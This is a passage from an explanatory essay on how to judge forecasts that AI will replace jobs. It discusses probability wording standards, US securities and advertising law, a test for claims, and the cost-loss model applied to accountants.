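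If Amodei softened his tone in May to help the share sale, it is unclear why he hardened it again as the sale approached. Perhaps alarm does not deter investors. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) quotes an analyst who doubted that investors would necessarily mind calls for a slowdown, although AI-related shares fell after Amodei made such a call in September. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November. Altman had said that an IPO before 2027 would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI.

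The evidence about jobs doesn't easily explain Amodei's two changes of tone either, since Anthropic's economist still found no significant effect on the US labour market in July. Amodei's June essay relies mainly on what AI might become able to do. He also wrote that he had warned about job losses to give governments and companies time to adapt, not to be a "prophet of doom".

The timing is weak evidence of anyone's motives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an executive who had learned from the data had a 60% chance of softening their tone in May 2026, and one who was trying to sell shares had an 80% chance. Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should then give the share sale a probability of only 57%. The real explanation could also be a mixture of the two. Instead of guessing at motives, a listener can note the speaker's interests and ask what evidence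 the forecast rests on.

### Standards for expressing uncertainty

Sherman Kent had found how differently his colleagues understood "serious possibility", so in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* he proposed that each such phrase stand for a fixed range of probabilities. He never persuaded all his colleagues to adopt his scale, but US intelligence agencies now have a similar one in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has its own.

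| Approximate phrase | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | No such phrase | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | No such phrase | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, or exceptionally unlikely | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

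Because the scales differ, an event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an American intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues also found that people in 24 countries read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numbers beside the words helped. Someone forecasting job losses should therefore give the probability as a number in the same sentence as the claim.

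Besides regulating wording, ICD 203 requires analysts to explain the basis for their judgements, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain changes from earlier judgements. Where appropriate, they should also identify signs that would change their conclusions.

ICD 203 and the IPCC both distinguish likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which describes how good the evidence for a judgement is. The IPCC rates confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and amount of evidence and how well it agrees. A person can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. They might give the same 50% chance that AI will be able to do all of an accountant's work by 2036, but with low confidence, because a few new results could move the estimate to 20% or 80%.

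ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. An analyst following it might write: "AI is very unlikely to halve paralegal employment by 2031. We have low confidence in this judgement, because few firms have used the newest AI agents for long."

### Laws on predictions and product claims

US securities law can penalise misleading forecasts, but it protects investors, not workers. Companies were often sued when their projections failed, so in 1995 Congress created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements such as revenue forecasts and business plans. A company that already files public reports can usually defeat a private lawsuit over such a statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements". The company must name important factors that could change the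 result, and a general remark that the future is uncertain isn't enough. The company is also protected if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

The safe harbour doesn't cover IPOs, which gave Anthropic a further reason to describe its risks thoroughly. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of the company's prospectus, the document describing a share offering to investors, ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The section covered possible catastrophes as well as ordinary business problems. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company warned investors that AI could concentrate wealth in ways that harm society.

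Securities law requires companies to describe important risks, but not to say how likely they are. A company could write thousands of words about job displacement without revealing whether it considers mass unemployment a 2% or a 40% risk. The law may even discourage candour. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) notes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document about the harm its products could do to everyone else. This would fill a gap, though it would help workers more if it included probabilities.

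The Supreme Court came closer to requiring a basis for predictions in a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company. It held that an opinion in a company's registration documents can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. However, only people who bought or sold shares can sue privately under the main US securities fraud rule, so a student who gave up accountancy after hearing a prediction in an interview could not use it.

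Consumer law is stricter about evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence they need depends on factors such as the harm the claim would do if false, the cost of testing it and what experts in the field would consider adequate.

In 2024 the FTC applied this rule to DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised to replace the legal industry with AI. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its product's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop advertising that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence. The FTC could act because DoNotPay was selling a product with abilities it hadn't demonstrated. A technologist who only predicts on a podcast that AI will replace lawyers by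 2035 isn't making a claim about a product for sale.

| Standard | Main demand | Legal force | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent's scale | A fixed range of probabilities for each phrase | None | Nobody, since it was a proposal |
| ICD 203 | Stated likelihoods, reasons and alternatives | An internal government directive | US intelligence agencies |
| IPCC guidance | Separate ratings of likelihood and confidence | None | IPCC authors, as a matter of policy |
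| Securities safe harbour | Specific cautions, in return for protection from some lawsuits | Yes, but companies can choose not to use it | Companies that already file public reports |
| FTC substantiation rule | A reasonable basis before making a claim | Yes | Businesses advertising in the United States |

Usually, none of these five standards applies to an executive's forecast about the whole labour market. Free-speech law would also make it hard for the US government to punish an honest opinion about the future, and few people would want it to. Journalists, employers and voters can still ask for what these standards require.

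### A test for any claim

A listener can ask eight questions about a claim that technology will, or won't, replace an occupation:

1. **Outcome:** What exactly will happen, and which statistic will show it?
2. **Date:** By when?
3. **Probability:** How likely is it?
4. **Base rate:** How often has this happened to comparable occupations?
5. **Mechanism:** How will better technology lead to fewer jobs, or why won't it?
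6. **Record:** How have all the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out?
7. **Interests:** What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim?
8. **Contrary evidence:** What would make the speaker lower the probability?

A public claim about job replacement most needs a specific outcome, a date and a probability, because nobody can score it if any of these is missing. The lack of a track record is less serious, since every forecaster starts without one, but fame doesn't make up for it. A forecaster's stake in the claim doesn't make it false, but it is a good reason to look harder at the evidence.

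Reassuring claims often do badly on this test too. Rogelberg describes a newspaper article in which David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, argued that the United States had always created new jobs after disruption and said he saw no reason for this to stop. Solomon cited history, including 145% growth in US civilian employment since 1962, but much of that growth came from a larger population. Total employment can also grow while an occupation disappears. He gave no date, probability or indication of what would change his mind.

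Solomon also has an interest. When Anthropic (2026) filed its public IPO documents in October, it listed Goldman Sachs as one of two banks where investors could get the prospectus. That doesn't show that the bank's business influenced him, because he had been making the same argument since at least late 2025. Readers should still know about it, just as they should know that Amodei runs a company that sells AI.

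### Rewriting a claim about accountants

"AI will wipe out accountancy" is an invented claim, but people make many like it. It fails almost every part of the test. Here is a version that passes, with invented figures and an invented speaker:

> There is a 10% chance that the Bureau of Labor Statistics will count fewer than half as many accountants and auditors in the United States in May 2036 as in May 2026. Fewer than about 4% of occupations have halved in a decade. My estimate is higher because AI can already do much of the routine checking, and I expect firms to need fewer people per client without finding enough new clients to compensate. If advertisements for junior accountants fall by more than half by the end of 2028, which I think has a 20% chance, I will raise my estimate to 25%. Otherwise I will lower it to about 6%. I previously gave about a 10% chance to 20 events, and three of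 them happened. I own shares in a company that makes accounting software.

Most newspapers could fit the first sentence of this claim in a headline, such as "One in ten chance that half of accounting jobs go by 2036", and put the rest in the article.

The rewritten claim also shows that an alarming statement and a reassuring one can express the same forecast. Someone who says there is a 90% chance that at least half of accounting jobs will survive until 2036 agrees with the speaker above. Two people who argue about whether AI will "wipe out accountancy" could find that they agree once they give their numbers.

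The reasons for a forecast need as much scrutiny as the number it gives. In 2019 Coelli and Borland argued in The Conversation that accountants were unlikely to lose their jobs to AI, partly because people usually considered interpreting information beyond AI's abilities. Language models now interpret financial documents every day. Coelli and Borland's conclusion could still be right, but one of their reasons no longer holds. If they had said that AI able to interpret accounts would count against their forecast, readers would have known when to revisit it.

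### Does a warning have to wait for proof?

The strongest objection to this test is that it could silence useful warnings. By the time employment statistics prove that AI is replacing accountants, many will already have lost their jobs. Altman defended his earlier warnings this way, saying he had seen a real risk and thought people should talk about it. Amodei adds that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI may change completely.

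It is true that people shouldn't wait for proof, but the test doesn't ask for any. It asks for a probability, which can be low. Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule, called the cost-loss model, to work out how low it can be. Suppose that preparing for an event costs C, and that preparation would prevent a loss of L if the event happened. If the event has a probability of p, preparation prevents an average loss of p × L. It is therefore worthwhile on average when:

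p × L > C, or p > C/L

If preparing costs $1 for every $20 of loss it would prevent, it is worth doing when the chance of that loss is above 1/20, or 5%. A fruit grower in that position should protect the trees even if the chance of frost is only 10%.

The next table applies the rule to an accountant who believes the 10% forecast. The costs and losses are invented and could be in thousands of dollars. Each row assumes the accountant makes only the preparation listed in that row.

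| Preparation | Cost | Loss prevented if the jobs go | Threshold | Average gain at 10% | Average gain at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a course in checking AI's work | 1 | 20 | 5% | +1 | +11 |
| Earn a second qualification | 4 | 20 | 20% | −2 | +8 |
| Leave for another career | 10 | 25 | 40% | −7.5 | +5 |

A 10% chance is enough to justify the course, so the speaker doesn't need to exaggerate. If the speaker says 60% to get attention, the accountant will also think changing careers is sensible, and will be 7.5 worse off on average for believing the claim. A speaker who says the jobs are completely safe does some harm too, because the accountant won't take the course.

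L includes only the loss that the preparation would prevent, so if the course would save the accountant from a loss of 5 instead of 20, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%. The rule can also set the threshold too high, because many families would reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid losing their home. Exaggerating L can make almost any precaution look worthwhile, even when p is accurate, so a warning should give reasons for the size of the loss as well as its probability.

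Waiting is sometimes the best choice when a step is expensive and hard to reverse. The accountant could take the course now and decide about a new career at the end of 2028, when the speaker has promised to update the forecast. If the estimate rose to 25%, the second qualification would become worthwhile, but leaving the profession still wouldn't.

Governments can sort policies in the same way. Amodei recommends better data on AI's effects on jobs, insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, and incentives for employers to keep staff. He would add long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Data collection is cheap, so it is worthwhile even if mass job losses are unlikely, while a national basic income is justified only if they are much more likely or there are clear signs that they have begun. In the jobs framework published with the essay, Anthropic's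 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company admits that it "cannot say how much" displacement AI will cause but argues for preparing anyway. The cost-loss rule supports that argument for the cheaper measures, though a rough range for the displacement would help governments choose among the more expensive ones.

### False alarms and false comfort

A false alarm can do lasting damage. A doctor who avoided radiology because of Hinton's advice missed a well-paid career, and patients have faced a shortage of radiologists. False alarms can also distort policy. The Conversation reports that Frey and Osborne's 47% figure led to calls in Australia and elsewhere for a basic income and a scheme to share the remaining work, though it only estimated exposure. Economist Stephen Lewarne, quoted by the R Street Institute, warns that governments preparing for "the wrong labour-market shock" can make it harder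 for people to adapt.

Repeated false alarms may also make people ignore a real one. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with higher false-alarm rates. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rate went with 12 to 29% more expected deaths. The effect may differ for jobs, because tornado warnings are far more frequent than forecasts of mass unemployment, but the public has already heard many predictions that robots will soon replace workers.

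Wrongly telling people their jobs are safe also harms them, though the harm is less visible because nobody records the courses they didn't take. The official 2008 projection gave telemarketers little warning that half their jobs would disappear. Swedish workers in declining occupations lost little of their later earnings on average, but if AI made many occupations shrink at once, workers would have fewer jobs to move to and could lose much more.

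A false alarm about job replacement is especially harmful to a 20-year-old choosing a degree, who may give up 40 years in a good occupation. False comfort is worse for a 50-year-old bookkeeper with a mortgage, who could have saved more or learned another job while still employed. A speaker who exaggerates the risk to protect the bookkeeper may mislead the student. If the speaker gives an honest probability instead, each of them can use the same forecast to make a different decision.

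Forecasts can also change what happens. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher quoted by Axios, argues that an executive who predicts that everyone will use AI is trying to get people to make it come true. For example, if students avoid accountancy because they expect AI to replace it, firms that can't find junior staff may buy more AI. But the same shortage could raise accountants' pay and attract students back, which would make the forecast less accurate.

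A successful warning can look like a false alarm. If a government responds to a forecast of mass layoffs by paying employers to keep their staff, and the layoffs never come, critics may say there was never any danger. A speaker can guard against this by making a conditional forecast, such as a 20% chance of mass layoffs if the government does nothing and 8% if it pays the subsidy. They have to give both numbers in advance, because otherwise they could use the subsidy to excuse a wrong forecast after the fact.
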